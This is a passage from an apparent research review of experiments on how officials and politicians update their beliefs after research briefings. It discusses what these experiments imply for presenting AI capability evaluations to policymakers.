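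In May the officials guessed, on average, that treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms would raise their earnings 20 years later by about 5%. They then read a short summary of a randomized trial that had found a 13% rise in hourly earnings. The econometrics group moved their guesses towards 13%, while the self-help group's average guess hardly changed. Among the officials trained in econometrics, the share who chose a deworming campaign over new school computer labs rose from 40% to 80%, even though the researchers had recommended the computer labs to everyone. Only those who had guessed below 13% switched to deworming.

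Six months after officials got the books, the training still affected how they read a new finding. Mehmood and colleagues measured the new belief about deworming immediately and did not measure it again, so the study does not show whether trained officials also remember findings for longer.

There are reasons to expect a smaller effect elsewhere. The course was compulsory, it counted towards the officials' final grade, and the best essays won vouchers worth up to $150, while a minister's two-hour briefing has none of these features. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) state that their study could reliably detect effects as small as 0.23 standard deviations, but by the usual formula two groups of 100 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more, unless earlier scores predict the outcomes very well. Small studies that find an effect often overestimate it. The researchers also registered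 the trial only in December 2022, more than a year after they had written up these results, so the registry can't show which outcomes they had planned to test.

The untrained group's behaviour is also puzzling. Officials in Nakajima's study gave a bare estimate a third of the weight on the day they saw it, and those in Lee's changed their positions after reading one sentence, yet the Pakistani officials given the self-help book ignored a randomized trial. The recommendation to choose computers may have put them off, or they may have known too little about trials to care. The gap between the two Pakistani groups depends partly on how unresponsive the untrained group was.

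### Numbers that officials believe but underuse

An official can accept a figure without responding to its size. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US federal employees to value government programmes that differed in impact. The participants were 192 people from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. The study varied how far a programme reached, what kind of outcome it improved and how long the effect lasted, as planned in Bell and Toma's (2021) registration, *Understanding and Improving Policymakers*.

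The employees' valuations had an elasticity of 0.33, so a programme with 1% more impact was worth only 0.33% more to them. At that rate, doubling the impact raises the valuation by about 26%, whereas someone who cared only about total impact would double their valuation.

Toma and Bell then tried two aids. One showed programmes side by side, and the other combined several features of a programme's impact into a single figure. The aids raised the elasticity by 0.20, to 0.53, so doubling the impact would now add about 44%. People who had used the aids also felt surer of their answers. According to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, officials who reported more experience with evaluation were no more sensitive to impact than the rest. The difficulty seems to be the sums, which almost anyone would find hard to do in their head.

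The employees could see the figures as they answered, so memory played no part. Toma and Bell's result suggests that an official may remember perfectly well that a model's score has doubled and still treat it as a slight improvement.

### From school lotteries to AI tests

All these findings concern effects that change little over time. Rent control's effect on housing won't change much in a year, so an official who remembers a sound study of it for that long is still well informed. To see how much this stability matters, suppose Ines Varga, the fictional official who thought AI models could manage one-hour tasks, reads METR's 16-hour result and responds as Nakajima's officials did.

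With an explanation, her estimate rises to about 2.6 hours on the day and falls back to about 1.7 after six weeks. With the bare number, it falls back to 1.2. If the true figure doubles every four months, it rises by about a third of a doubling in those six weeks, while her estimate drops by more than half a doubling even with the explanation. Fading therefore widens the gap more at first, but over a year growth in the true figure widens it more, because that figure rises by three doublings and she can lose at most the 1.4 doublings she gained on the first day.

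Explaining an AI test may also affect officials differently from explaining a lottery. Learning about the lottery makes the estimate more convincing because it rules out an obvious objection, that charter schools might attract better students. In an honest account of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, many readers would find objections they hadn't thought of, such as the absence of active defenders. Officials who read it might put less weight on the headline and form a more accurate belief.

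Nakajima and Lee both used findings on charter schools or rent control from university researchers, who weren't evaluating their own products, whereas many AI results come from the company that built the model. Nakajima's officials put less weight on other policymakers' forecast (24.8%) than on the researchers' estimate (35.5%), so the source may matter, but the two groups also saw different numbers. None of these experiments varied the source while keeping the result the same.

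Nakajima found that less certain officials changed their beliefs more, so a first AI disclosure could shift beliefs more than a charter school study did. At every level of government that Lee surveyed, at least 69% of officials already knew something about needle exchanges, GMO foods and rent control. Far fewer will have a settled view on how many steps of a network attack a model can complete. That uncertainty would also leave them open to persuasion by whoever briefs them next, including a company with the opposite message.

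General training should go out of date more slowly than any score, but officials would need a different course from the econometrics one the Pakistani trainees took. Those trainees learned to value randomized trials, and the amount of public money they would spend on correlational data fell by about a third. A capability evaluation usually has no control group, because it tests whether a model can do something at all, so an official with that training might wrongly dismiss it. Officials would do better to learn to ask how many attempts the model had, what help the testers gave it and how closely the task resembled the real-world one.

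Toma and Bell's side-by-side aid is easier to adopt. AISI already compares Mythos Preview with the next best model this way. A quarterly report on a fixed set of tests could print the previous result beside the new one, so officials would see the change even if they had forgotten every earlier report.

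## Officials compared with citizens and specialists

An official who gives a research finding only a third of the weight may do so because of the job, or may be reacting as most people would. To find out which, researchers have to give officials and another group the same test. The answer affects how much researchers can learn about officials from studies of citizens.

### Hopeful and confident policymakers

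The World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank run week-long workshops where government officials and researchers design studies of development programmes together. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed people at eight of these workshops between 2017 and 2019, and others by video call and at the two banks' headquarters. About 84 of the 400 respondents were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. About half of the rest were researchers, and the others were practitioners, who run programmes for the banks and other aid agencies.

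Respondents imagined a place where 90% of children were already enrolled in school. They guessed how much enrolment would change if the government paid families to send their children to school or provided free school meals. Like Nakajima's officials, they assigned probabilities to several possible effects.

Policymakers expected the largest effects, followed by practitioners and then researchers. Policymakers were also surer of their guesses than researchers were, although they reported knowing less about the programmes. Even so, their best guesses were distributed much like the results of real studies of cash payments, which averaged 4.4 percentage points within the range the question allowed. Policymakers may therefore have been about right as a group but individually too sure of their guesses.

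Vivalt and Coville then showed everyone two invented study results, one of which was always two points above or below the person's own guess. People who saw the higher result had about twice the odds of giving the new information more than half the weight. Vivalt and Coville model this bias as people reading each result as slightly better than it is. The typical policymaker added 0.52 points to each result, compared with 0.22 for practitioners and 0.18 for researchers.

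Suppose a policymaker expects a gain of 2 points and gives a new study as much weight as her own estimate. If the study finds a gain of 4, she should raise her estimate to 3, but she raises it to about 3.3. If the study finds no gain, she should lower her estimate to 1, but she lowers it only to about 1.3. Her estimate therefore changes by about 1.3 points after good news and only about 0.7 after bad news.

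The difference between 0.52 and 0.18 could be due to chance, but with only about 84 policymakers the study doesn't show that the groups are equally biased.

AI evaluations are often not clearly good or bad news. A model that finds flaws in software is good news to a minister who wants to use it for defence, but bad news to one who is worried about attackers. If officials give more weight to what they regard as good news, the same report could move these two ministers' beliefs further apart.

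The evidence that people neglect uncertainty is weaker. Respondents who saw results with wide confidence intervals should have moved less than those who saw narrow ones. Respondents adjusted for this difference significantly less than Bayes' rule requires in only one of three versions of the analysis. The data were also messy, since just 55% of the answers implied a weight between 0 and 1. Respondents did react to uncertainty when they divided up a small amount of real money. They allocated 8.4 percentage points less to cash payments when the results had wide intervals, and 7.1 points more when the estimates were one point higher.

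Vivalt and Coville simulated how the two biases would build up in a typical respondent who reads six studies. She ends up expecting a gain of 4.5 points, while an unbiased reader would expect 4.1. Her 95% range is 2.2 points wide when it should be 3.2. The simulated errors persist even as the number of studies approaches 50. Repeated reporting could therefore make an official more certain without making her more accurate, if she misreads every report in the same direction.

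Despite their confidence, the policymakers gave new results about as much weight as a comparison group of online workers did. Practitioners and researchers gave the results roughly 13 to 16 percentage points less weight than the online workers did.

In a further experiment, 877 online workers offered more for a study with a 99% confidence interval than for one with a 95% interval, even when both conveyed the same precision. They valued studies more sensibly when they saw sample sizes instead. Vivalt and Coville didn't repeat this experiment with officials, but it is a reason to report "3 of 10 attempts", as AISI did for its simulated network attack, rather than 30% with a confidence interval.

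### A savings offer that almost nobody took up

Many US states try to persuade families to open tax-free college savings accounts by offering a small first deposit. Illinois tested this by emailing 7,500 residents and offering them $10, $50, $100 or nothing. Four people opened an account, including one who had been offered nothing.

Briscese and List (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, asked 143 officials to forecast these results. Most of the officials worked in state treasurers' offices, which run such accounts. A representative sample of 1,200 Americans made the same forecasts, and people in both groups could win a voucher for accuracy. Briscese and List then showed the result to about half of the officials and two-thirds of the public sample, and asked everyone to forecast the results of a larger trial with 150,000 people.

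| Average forecast | State officials | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Share who would open an account with no deposit offered, first trial | 5% | 8% |
| Gain from the most effective deposit, larger trial, without seeing the first result | 19.5 points | 34.5 points |
| Gain from the most effective deposit, larger trial, after seeing the first result | 1.1 points | 4.6 points |

The officials' forecasts were more accurate than the public's, but they still overestimated sign-ups without a deposit by a factor of more than 90. In the larger trial, the most effective deposit raised sign-ups by only 0.03 points. Both groups cut their forecasts by around 90% after seeing the first result, a far bigger change than Nakajima found among education officials. The bigger change is unsurprising because the second forecast concerned almost the same email, so these officials hardly had to generalize.

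Near the end of their survey, Briscese and List asked how well such deposits work in the respondent's own state. Among members of the public, seeing the trial result multiplied the odds of answering "ineffective" rather than "effective" by about seven. Among officials, it multiplied the odds by 1.7, an increase that could be due to chance. The two groups used slightly different answer scales, so the comparison is rough, but the difference between the groups is probably real. Officials whose agencies already offered such deposits were less likely than other officials to call them ineffective. They may have been defending their own programmes or known of other evidence.

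So the officials accepted the result as a fact about one trial without clearly changing their general view. Officials briefed on AISI's simulated attack could respond the same way. They might correctly predict how a model would do on a repeat of the test and still believe that their own department's network is safe.

Briscese and List also conclude that the disappointing result made officials less interested in experiments in general. Officials who saw it rated their interest in attending a meeting about joint research at 60%, compared with 67% for those who didn't. Only 4% of them clicked on a link to learn about randomized trials, compared with 11% of those who didn't see the result. Neither difference quite reaches the usual standard for statistical significance, and the second is a difference between about three people and eight. Briscese and List preregistered their analysis of the public's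 survey but not of the officials' survey.

The officials' answers to a question about money, however, suggest that they have no special aversion to experiments. Given an imaginary $100,000, officials who had seen the result put 31% into a trial of a different idea, compared with 21% among those who hadn't. They put less into further trials of the same deposits, so the total for trials of any kind hardly changed, from 70% to 67%. Among the public, this total fell further, from 77% to 71%. If officials had a special aversion to experiments, one would expect the larger fall among them.

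The public's stated support for policy experiments, however, stayed the same, while trust in the competence and integrity of the agency that had run the trial fell. A short explanation of why disappointing results are useful reduced the damage to the agency's reputation for competence, but not for integrity. An official who expects this reaction has a reason to avoid experiments even if she believes in them.

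Briscese and List (2026), in a plan also titled *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, describe a follow-up to test why officials lose interest in experiments. State officials forecast the result of a different trial, in which letters telling employees how their colleagues saved for retirement had no detectable effect. A third of the officials don't see the result, a third see only the result, and a third also see reasons to consider the study reliable. Those reasons should help maintain interest if officials lose it because they distrust the study, but should make little difference if they simply dislike experiments with disappointing results.

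Officials also divide 100 lottery tickets between two prizes: a $1,000 donation to charity and free help from University of Chicago researchers to evaluate a programme of their choice. To show interest in experiments, they must therefore give up some chance of winning the donation. In other questions, they say how much they would worry about press criticism, budget cuts and their own reputation if a programme they ran turned out not to work.

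Briscese and List planned to recruit between 100 and 300 officials, starting around a conference in June 2026. No results appear to be public yet. They calculate that they need about 290 people to detect a fall in interest as large as the first one, even with a lenient statistical test. With fewer, they could easily find no difference between the two groups that see the result, even if the reasons matter. The plan includes no members of the public and no later survey, so it can't show whether any aversion is specific to officials or how long it lasts.

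### Politicians who misread a table

The savings officials run programmes that someone else created, whereas elected politicians have usually taken public positions, which may give them more reason to resist evidence. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2017), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues surveyed 954 Danish local councillors, 39% of the country's total, and later asked 1,006 citizens the same questions.

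One question gave the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two schools. The first had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, and the second had 47 and 9. The second school did better, with 84% satisfied compared with 77%, but a reader has to do some arithmetic to see it. Some people saw the schools labelled A and B, while others saw one labelled public and the other private, in a country where politicians often argue about private provision of public services.

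With neutral labels, about three-quarters of the politicians chose the right school, whatever they thought about private provision. When the options were labelled public and private, in this test and a similar one on road maintenance, 84% to 98% of politicians answered correctly if the numbers suited their views, but only 38% to 61% did if the numbers strongly contradicted them. Citizens showed a similar bias on schools and no clear bias on roads. Overall, Baekgaard and colleagues found no significant difference between politicians and citizens.

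The politicians who answered wrongly may still have been reasonable. With so few parents, a gap of seven points could easily be chance, so a councillor with good grounds for preferring public schools should probably still prefer them after seeing the table. But the question was which school did better based on the information given, and that was clear from the table. A politician who got it wrong either misread the numbers or refused to go along with the exercise.

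Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to weaken the influence of people's existing views. They tested this by showing respondents results from a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after injuries. Respondents saw results for one, three or five kinds of injury, and the same provider did better by a similar margin for each kind.

Contrary to the expectation, more evidence did not weaken the politicians' bias, and may have strengthened it. The published estimates imply that, when the private provider did better, politicians who most strongly supported private provision chose correctly 77% of the time with one line of evidence and 92% with five. For the strongest supporters of public provision, the figure fell from 50% to 42%. The gap therefore grew from about 28 points to 50. When the public provider did better, the gap also grew, from 39 points to 57, but that increase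 could be due to chance. Among citizens, the gaps were slightly smaller with five lines in both cases, which could also be due to chance.

However, all five lines appeared on the page at once, which is very different from five reports over a year. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, Dahlmann and Petersen discuss these findings, which they helped produce, and still expect evidence to change politicians' attitudes eventually. They argue that few politicians, at least in Denmark, can stay credible if they keep denying clear evidence. That is plausible and would favour repeated reporting, but the experiment did not test it.

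### When politicians have to give reasons

Politicians have to defend their judgements in debates and interviews, which might make them more careful. Researchers tested this with 889 Danish councillors and 2,109 citizens, using a similar table about care for the elderly. They told some participants in advance that they would have to write an argument for someone who disagreed. The table below gives the estimated chance of a correct answer for people whose views the numbers fully supported or fully contradicted.

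| Group | Numbers support their views | Numbers contradict their views | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians, no reasons required | 92% | 57% | 35 points |
| Politicians, reasons required | 98% | 44% | 54 points |
| Citizens, no reasons required | 83% | 32% | 51 points |
| Citizens, reasons required | 81% | 47% | 34 points |

When nobody had to give reasons, the bias did not differ significantly between politicians and citizens. Having to give reasons made politicians significantly more biased and seemed to make citizens less biased, though the result for citizens is only borderline. In a separate experiment, councillors who had to justify their answer spent a fifth longer looking at the information. They may have used the extra time to build a case for what they already thought.

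If this carries over to AI, the setting of a disclosure matters as well as its content. A legislator who sees a test result in a private briefing can change her mind quietly, but she may look for reasons to dismiss it if she first sees it in a televised hearing, where she has to defend what she said last month. The pressure of a real hearing could have a different effect, though, because the Danish experiment involved invented numbers and an argument of at most three lines.

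### Age and education, or the job itself

Officials are often older and better educated than the public, and in many places a larger share of them are men. If those characteristics affect how people learn, officials and citizens will react differently even if holding office itself has no effect on how they learn.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that graduates give a report a weight of 0.4 and everyone else gives it 0.2, and that 80% of officials are graduates compared with 30% of the public. The average official then gives the report a weight of 0.36 and the average citizen 0.26. Education explains the whole difference, because an official and a citizen with the same education would react identically, but a researcher who overlooked this might conclude that officials are more open to evidence. In that case, researchers could learn a lot about officials by counting graduates more heavily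 in a survey of the public, which is far cheaper than recruiting ministers.

The justification experiment is the best evidence against this view. The difference between politicians and citizens remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and education. Greater interest in politics does not explain it either, because the citizens most interested in politics behaved least like politicians. Bias increased among councillors who had been in office for five years or more, but not among those elected in the previous year. This suggests politicians learn on the job to defend a position. But the researchers had not designed the experiment to compare long-serving and new councillors. Voters may also re-elect the politicians who were most stubborn to begin with, in which case experience would not be the cause.

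Most other comparisons show little difference in how people learn, so there is little for either theory to explain. Vivalt and Coville found similar biases across their groups, as did Baekgaard and colleagues. Studies in Belgium, Canada and Israel have found sitting politicians at least as prone as the public to various common errors of judgement.

The groups differ much more clearly in what they believe beforehand, but this may be due to what they know rather than the positions they hold. Vivalt and Coville suggest that policymakers and researchers start with different beliefs because they have seen different evidence. Consistent with this explanation, members of the public in the savings survey who already knew about the college accounts made less optimistic forecasts, closer to those of the officials. An AI evaluation may therefore surprise a legislator about as much as a voter if neither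 has followed the subject, and both may be more surprised than an official who works with the technology.

### Incentives, time and advisers

Researchers have measured officials' starting beliefs and confidence directly, and in Denmark they have measured how politicians resist unwelcome numbers. The usual explanations for differences between officials and citizens or specialists are that officials have careers to protect, too little time to read, and advisers who read for them. These explanations are mostly inferences, because none of the experiments varied these factors.

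Research on incentives is the most advanced. Briscese and List showed that a disappointing trial reduces public trust in an agency, and in a follow-up they ask officials whether they fear this. But officials who worry about bad press may differ in other ways from those who don't. A stronger test would be to tell a randomly chosen half of the officials that their agency's results will be published, then compare the two groups' choices.

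The amount of time officials have could affect the results in either direction. Half of the officials in the savings study finished their survey within about 14 minutes. At work, an official may have two minutes for an AI evaluation, or she may spend a week on it because her minister has asked for advice. To measure the effect of time, researchers would have to limit it for some officials and not for others.

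The main difficulty in applying these studies to ministers is that respondents answered on their own, whereas a minister often reads a summary written by an adviser. Vivalt and Coville point out that senior policymakers may rely on briefings from people like those they surveyed. If an adviser reads a result as slightly better than it is, and the minister does the same with the adviser's note, the two errors add up. But a good adviser could also catch the minister's mistake. Giving the same evaluation directly to some ministers, and through their advisers to others, would show which happens more often.

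All of these comparisons also cover only people's first reactions. In the savings survey, even the "later" forecast came minutes after the result. Officials and citizens who change their minds by the same amount at first could still forget at different speeds. Officials who work on AI see reminders of a test every week, which should help them remember it, but they also hear from more people who want to change their minds. Until someone surveys both groups again after some months, it is only an assumption that officials forget at the same rate as the public.

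## Field experiments on what officials do after a briefing

A few experiments have tracked what officials did after a briefing, once they were back at work. The longest began in Brasília in October and November 2016, when Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan association, held a training convention for newly elected mayors. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them by email and text message to a session on raising local tax revenue. The other 937 were the control group.

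In a 45-minute session, an instructor explained how researchers test policies, showed a template for a tax reminder letter, and went through several studies in which such letters had raised payments. She then took questions, and each mayor got a printed summary to take home. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers phoned mayors and senior tax officials and asked whether their municipality sent reminders. The interviewers didn't know which group each municipality was in.

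### Being invited and turning up

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. Some of the others were networking or at other sessions, and some never got the message because the association had old contact details. Fewer than 1% of the control group attended.

In the control group, 31.7% of municipalities used reminders by the time of the survey. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points. They couldn't simply compare mayors who attended with mayors who didn't, because those who came were younger and more likely to have degrees, and may have been keener to raise money in the first place. They used the random invitation instead:

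effect of attending = difference in adoption between invited and uninvited mayors ÷ difference in attendance between them

Since attending raised adoption by about 10 points and 38% of invited mayors attended, the invitation itself raised adoption by about 4 points, or about four extra municipalities sending reminders for every 100 mayors invited. The 4-point effect is the relevant one for an institute deciding whether to organize a voluntary briefing. An institute that could require attendance might hope for 10 points, although officials required to attend may respond less than volunteers do.

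The formula assumes that the invitation had no effect on mayors who stayed away. Hjort and colleagues later emailed those mayors a link to the summary. Few clicked on it, but if any of them introduced reminders as a result, the 10-point figure is slightly too high.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points, so the result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. This is largely because of low attendance, which shrank the difference between the two groups to about 38% of the effect of attending. The study therefore needed roughly seven times as many mayors as it would have if everyone had come.

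Other answers in the survey make the result more believable. The estimate was 10.3 points when Hjort and colleagues used only the answers of tax officials, who had less reason than mayors to please the organizers. The session didn't cover electronic purchasing of supplies and had no detectable effect on whether municipalities used it, so the invited group wasn't just saying yes to everything. The session also had no detectable effect on the use of financial rewards for paying on time, which might have changed if mayors had just started to think more about tax.

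The research findings themselves may have made no difference. Some mayors may never have heard of reminder letters, or may have wanted a recommendation from people they trusted. To find out, the researchers would have needed another group that received the template and advice but none of the evidence. They also couldn't observe whether the letters brought in more money.

### What remained of the belief

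The interviewers also asked how much reminders would raise tax payments in the respondent's own municipality. The main figure presented in the session was 12%. Guesses in the control group missed this by about 7 percentage points on average. Attending the session reduced the error by 1.4 points, or 20%, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

In the learning formula, reducing everyone's error by a fifth means giving the new figure a weight of 0.2. Nakajima's education officials gave an explained finding the same weight after six weeks, whereas the Brazilian officials answered at least 15 months after their session. The two measures differ too much for a close comparison, but the Brazilian result is the best available evidence that one briefing can change officials' beliefs for more than a year.

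The evidence is still weak. Hjort and colleagues advise caution because the phone survey was short and gave respondents no help in judging what a large or small effect would be. Nobody recorded what the mayors believed before the session or right after it, so the study can't provide a persistence ratio. The improvement among mayors alone was 1.2 points, which could be chance. Among tax officials, whom the researchers hadn't invited, it was 1.5 points. Someone must have told them about the session or shown them the summary, so some of what an attendee learned may remain in the office after that person leaves.

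Sending the letters may also have helped officials keep the belief. An official who sends reminders every year has to think about them and can see whether people pay. But this probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Even if the extra adopters, about a tenth of those who attended, had gone from the average error to none, the average error would have fallen by only 0.7 points, half the improvement the survey found. The survey's estimate is too imprecise, however, to rule out that sending the letters explains all of it.

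### Why an action can outlast the belief behind it

The adoption result is compatible with a belief that faded much sooner. About 84% of the mayors were due to start a first term in January 2017, so most had to remember the session, or keep the summary, for at least a month or so before they could act. After that, adoption required only a single decision.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a briefing raises the chance of adopting a policy by 5 percentage points in the first month, and that this effect halves every month as the belief fades. The monthly effects of 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on add up to almost 10 points, with 8.75 of them in the first three months. If nobody has a reason to cancel the policy, researchers who return after 18 months will find adoption nearly 10 points higher and almost nothing left of the belief.

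A late survey of actions can also miss a lasting belief if the official never got the money or authority to act on it.

Hjort and colleagues couldn't observe what mayors believed when deciding to send the letters. To separate the two kinds of persistence, researchers would need the date of each decision and several surveys of beliefs around that date, but none of the experiments below has both.

### What officials would give up to learn a result

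The same team tested beliefs more closely with 764 other participants at 14 municipal conferences in 2017 and 2018. Almost half were mayors, and the rest were deputy mayors, local legislators and heads of municipal departments. Working alone on a tablet, they guessed how much a programme for young children would raise cognitive test scores in their own municipality. The team then offered them the result of one of four real trials, from Colombia, Jamaica, Michigan and the United States as a whole.

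Participants had 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could spend some of them on the result. They named the most tickets they would give up for it, and the tablet drew a number at random. If that number was no higher than their own, they got the result and gave up the number of tickets drawn, so they gained nothing by naming a false maximum. The number drawn was zero for 80% to 90% of participants, which let the researchers see how even the less interested officials reacted.

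On average, officials offered 45 tickets, worth very roughly $36, and 99% offered something. The offers show real curiosity, but these officials had already agreed to spend half an hour on a survey, and they were offering their own tickets rather than their municipality's money.

Participants gave the first result they saw an average weight of 0.37. Some then saw a second trial and gave it an average weight of 0.26. By Bayes' rule, someone who gives one study a weight of 0.37 should give about 0.27 to a second, equally informative study, because the first has made her surer of her answer. A smaller response to a second report therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people are bored.

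Officials' responses varied widely around the averages. About 28% didn't change their guess, 15% moved away from the result, and 13% overshot it. Some of this comes from rounding, because they could only answer in steps of 0.1 standard deviations.

Officials responded to sample size, but too little. The national US trial had 38 times as many participants as the one in Michigan. If sample size were all that mattered, officials should have given it 38 times as much weight relative to their prior beliefs, but they gave it only 5.4 times as much. This is a reason to doubt that readers of an AI evaluation will distinguish enough between 10 attempts and 100, even if the report gives the number.

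Vivalt and Coville found that policymakers read results as slightly better than they are, but Hjort and colleagues found no sign that good news moved officials more than bad news. Officials who became more optimistic because of the results also offered more tickets for practical advice on setting up a programme. This links belief to an interest in acting, but both were measured within the same half hour.

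### Briefings on bills before a legislature

Legislators usually can't enact a policy alone, so researchers look at smaller steps, such as whether they cosponsor a bill (publicly add their name to it). In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Zelizer tested whether information affects cosponsorship by giving members of a US state legislature research on a random selection of bills about military veterans. He worked as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group, and briefed 76 legislators one at a time over a month (described in his dissertation, *Legislating while Learning*, 2018).

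In one field experiment, legislators were 60% more likely to cosponsor a bill if they had been briefed on it, an increase of about 5 percentage points. One bill contained a drafting mistake, and legislators who heard about the mistake became less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. This is only one bill, but it suggests that legislators responded to the content of the briefings and not just to the attention the briefings drew to bills.

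The extra information also divided legislators further, because those already inclined to support a bill became more likely to do so, while those inclined against it weren't persuaded. In a separate experiment, by contrast, a bipartisan caucus of new members discussed randomly chosen bills, and support for those bills rose, especially among legislators from the party opposite the sponsor's. A briefing that members of both parties discuss together may therefore divide them less than private briefings do.

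Information also spread between legislators who shared an office. Using data from his experiment and a repeat of it the following year, Zelizer estimates that having a briefed officemate was nearly 80% as effective as a briefing. The information spread only for bills that reached the floor, where members had to vote. Like the Brazilian tax officials, these legislators learned from a briefing they hadn't attended. A trial that puts officemates in different groups will therefore underestimate the briefing's effect.

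The choice of subject probably helped. None of the 579 lobbyists registered in the state represented veterans, and the legislature no longer had a committee devoted to them, having abolished its joint committee on veterans in a wider reorganization. The typical member of the lower house cosponsored 12.5% of veterans bills in the committee's last two-year term but only 4.7% in the next. Cosponsorship of other bills did not fall similarly.

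Zelizer's explanation is that the committee had supplied information that members needed before they would take a position. If so, this is weak evidence that support can drop when a regular source of information disappears. However, the committee was not abolished at random, and other things may have changed at the same time.

### The same research from a different messenger

In the repeat experiment, two people gave legislators the same research. One was a member of the legislature's staff, and the other was a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues and knew many of the members. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports that the staff member met 25 of his 29 legislators and the campaigner met 22 of his 24.

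Legislators supported 26.7% of bills when the staff member was assigned to brief them, 13.5% when the campaigner was, and 16.3% in the control group. However, two popular bills happened to come up disproportionately often in the staff member's briefings. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimate that the staff member raised support by 4.0 percentage points and the campaigner lowered it by 1.2. They conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists.

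The conclusion is plausible, but these numbers don't fully support it. The 95% interval for the staff member's effect runs from about minus 2 to plus 10, which includes zero, and the 5-point gap between the two messengers could also be chance. The best reason to believe in the staff member's effect is that Zelizer had found a similar one a year earlier. The campaigner's result also comes from only one person, and a more persuasive campaigner might have done better, so a firmer test would need several messengers of each kind.

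The setting may matter too. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and colleagues (2022) in which lobbyists changed legislators' public positions by taking their staff to dinner, but not by meeting them in the capitol building.

### Information sent by email

Most officials will receive an AI evaluation as a document or a link, not in a private conversation. The other three experiments by Camp and colleagues, in a Northern state, tested something closer to this. In 2016, a college's lobbyist asked 210 legislators to tweet their support for two education programmes and sent each of them a page of research on one of the two, chosen at random. Legislators tweeted in 1.4% of cases where they had the research and 2.9% where they didn't. When the experiment was repeated in 2017, with copies also sent by post, the rates were 2.4% and 3.4%. In 2018, the president of a trade association emailed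 half of 196 legislators about student aid, and nobody in either half tweeted his suggested slogan.

None of these differences is significant. Some replies showed that staff had read the emails, but asking a legislator to tweet for a lobbyist is an unusual request, and so few did it that the trials provide little evidence about what anyone believed.

The 2016 and 2017 trials covered mostly the same people and the same two programmes, so they also tested the effect of repetition. Support was 2.4% among legislators who never got the research on a programme, 3.2% among those who got it in one year, and 1.2% among those who got it in both. Camp and colleagues take this as a sign that repeated contact doesn't help. But the first figure represents only two tweets and the last only one, so the trials could have missed even a large benefit from repetition.

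In a much bigger trial, reported in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 3,034 US state legislators on health committees to receive research summaries during the COVID-19 pandemic and 1,016 to receive none. Over about a year, the researchers sent each legislator in the first group, and any staff, up to 75 emails. Each email contained a link to a short fact sheet on a subject such as mask wearing or drug use, and an offer to answer questions. Legislative staff had helped choose the subjects. Each mailing led to an average of about two serious exchanges, such as a request for a meeting.

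Scott and colleagues then searched legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for about 200 phrases associated with research. Legislators who got the emails wrote 24% more posts containing such phrases (95% interval 4% to 48%). The absolute difference was small. Over 16 months, legislators averaged 1.6 such posts in the email group and 1.4 in the control group, and about 70% of legislators wrote none.

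The language of the posts also changed. Posts with terms from data analysis rose by 67%, while posts about producing or sharing new research fell by 69%. (The paper's abstract gives this fall as 31%, apparently a misreading of a ratio of 0.31.) Perhaps legislators who already had plenty of research saw less need for more, but these were secondary analyses of small numbers of posts.

This trial can't show whether repeated reporting works better than a one-off disclosure, because no group received only one email. It also didn't measure beliefs, and a legislator could use more scientific vocabulary without having changed her mind. Scott and colleagues didn't check whether the posts were accurate, and they stopped counting three months after the last email, which was too early to show whether the habit lasted.

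Officials may also ignore information because they don't want it. Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, concluded from a field experiment that most US state legislators don't care about learning what the public thinks. Brazilian mayors, by contrast, gave up lottery tickets to get research findings, but they were already sitting at a tablet, whereas busy legislators had to choose to look. A politician may also feel she knows her voters better than any survey does. An institute that publishes AI evaluations can't assume that officials who ought to want the results will open them.

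### How AI disclosures compare

The table compares the experiments. Any time range it gives is the interval between the briefing and the researchers' measurement.

| Experiment | Share reached | What officials did | When measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hjort and colleagues, session for mayors | 38% of those invited | Sent tax reminders | 15–24 months | About 10 points for attending, 4 for an invitation |
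| Zelizer, private briefings | 76 legislators in person | Cosponsored a bill | Same legislative session | About 5 points |
| Camp and colleagues, staff member | 86% | Cosponsored a bill | Same legislative session | 4 points, could be chance |
| Camp and colleagues, campaigner | 92% | Cosponsored a bill | Same legislative session | −1 point, could be chance |
| Camp and colleagues, three email trials | Unclear | Tweeted support | Same legislative session | −1 to 0 points, could be chance |
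| Scott and colleagues, up to 75 emails | Unclear | Used research terms in posts | During the emails and for three months after | 24% more posts |

Every action in the table was easy to take. Reminder letters cost little to send and upset few people, and cosponsoring a bill or writing a post takes minutes. The experiments therefore don't show whether a briefing would lead officials to do something expensive or controversial, such as licensing advanced AI models.

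The mayors could also use the reminder letters right away, because they left with a template and had the authority to adopt it. An AI evaluation usually describes what a model can do and leaves officials to decide how to respond. If Ines Varga, the fictional infrastructure official, receives the test result with a draft order on faster security updates that she can sign that week, her position resembles the mayors'. A legislator at the same briefing is in a very different position, because she would need a committee, a majority and probably a budget. Zelizer's experiment is the closest match for her, but only if a relevant bill is already pending.

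The veterans bills are only weak evidence that a government institute or a legislature's own staff would have more influence than a developer. A briefing on AI will also face more rival messages than one on veterans' affairs did in that state, where no registered lobbyists represented veterans.

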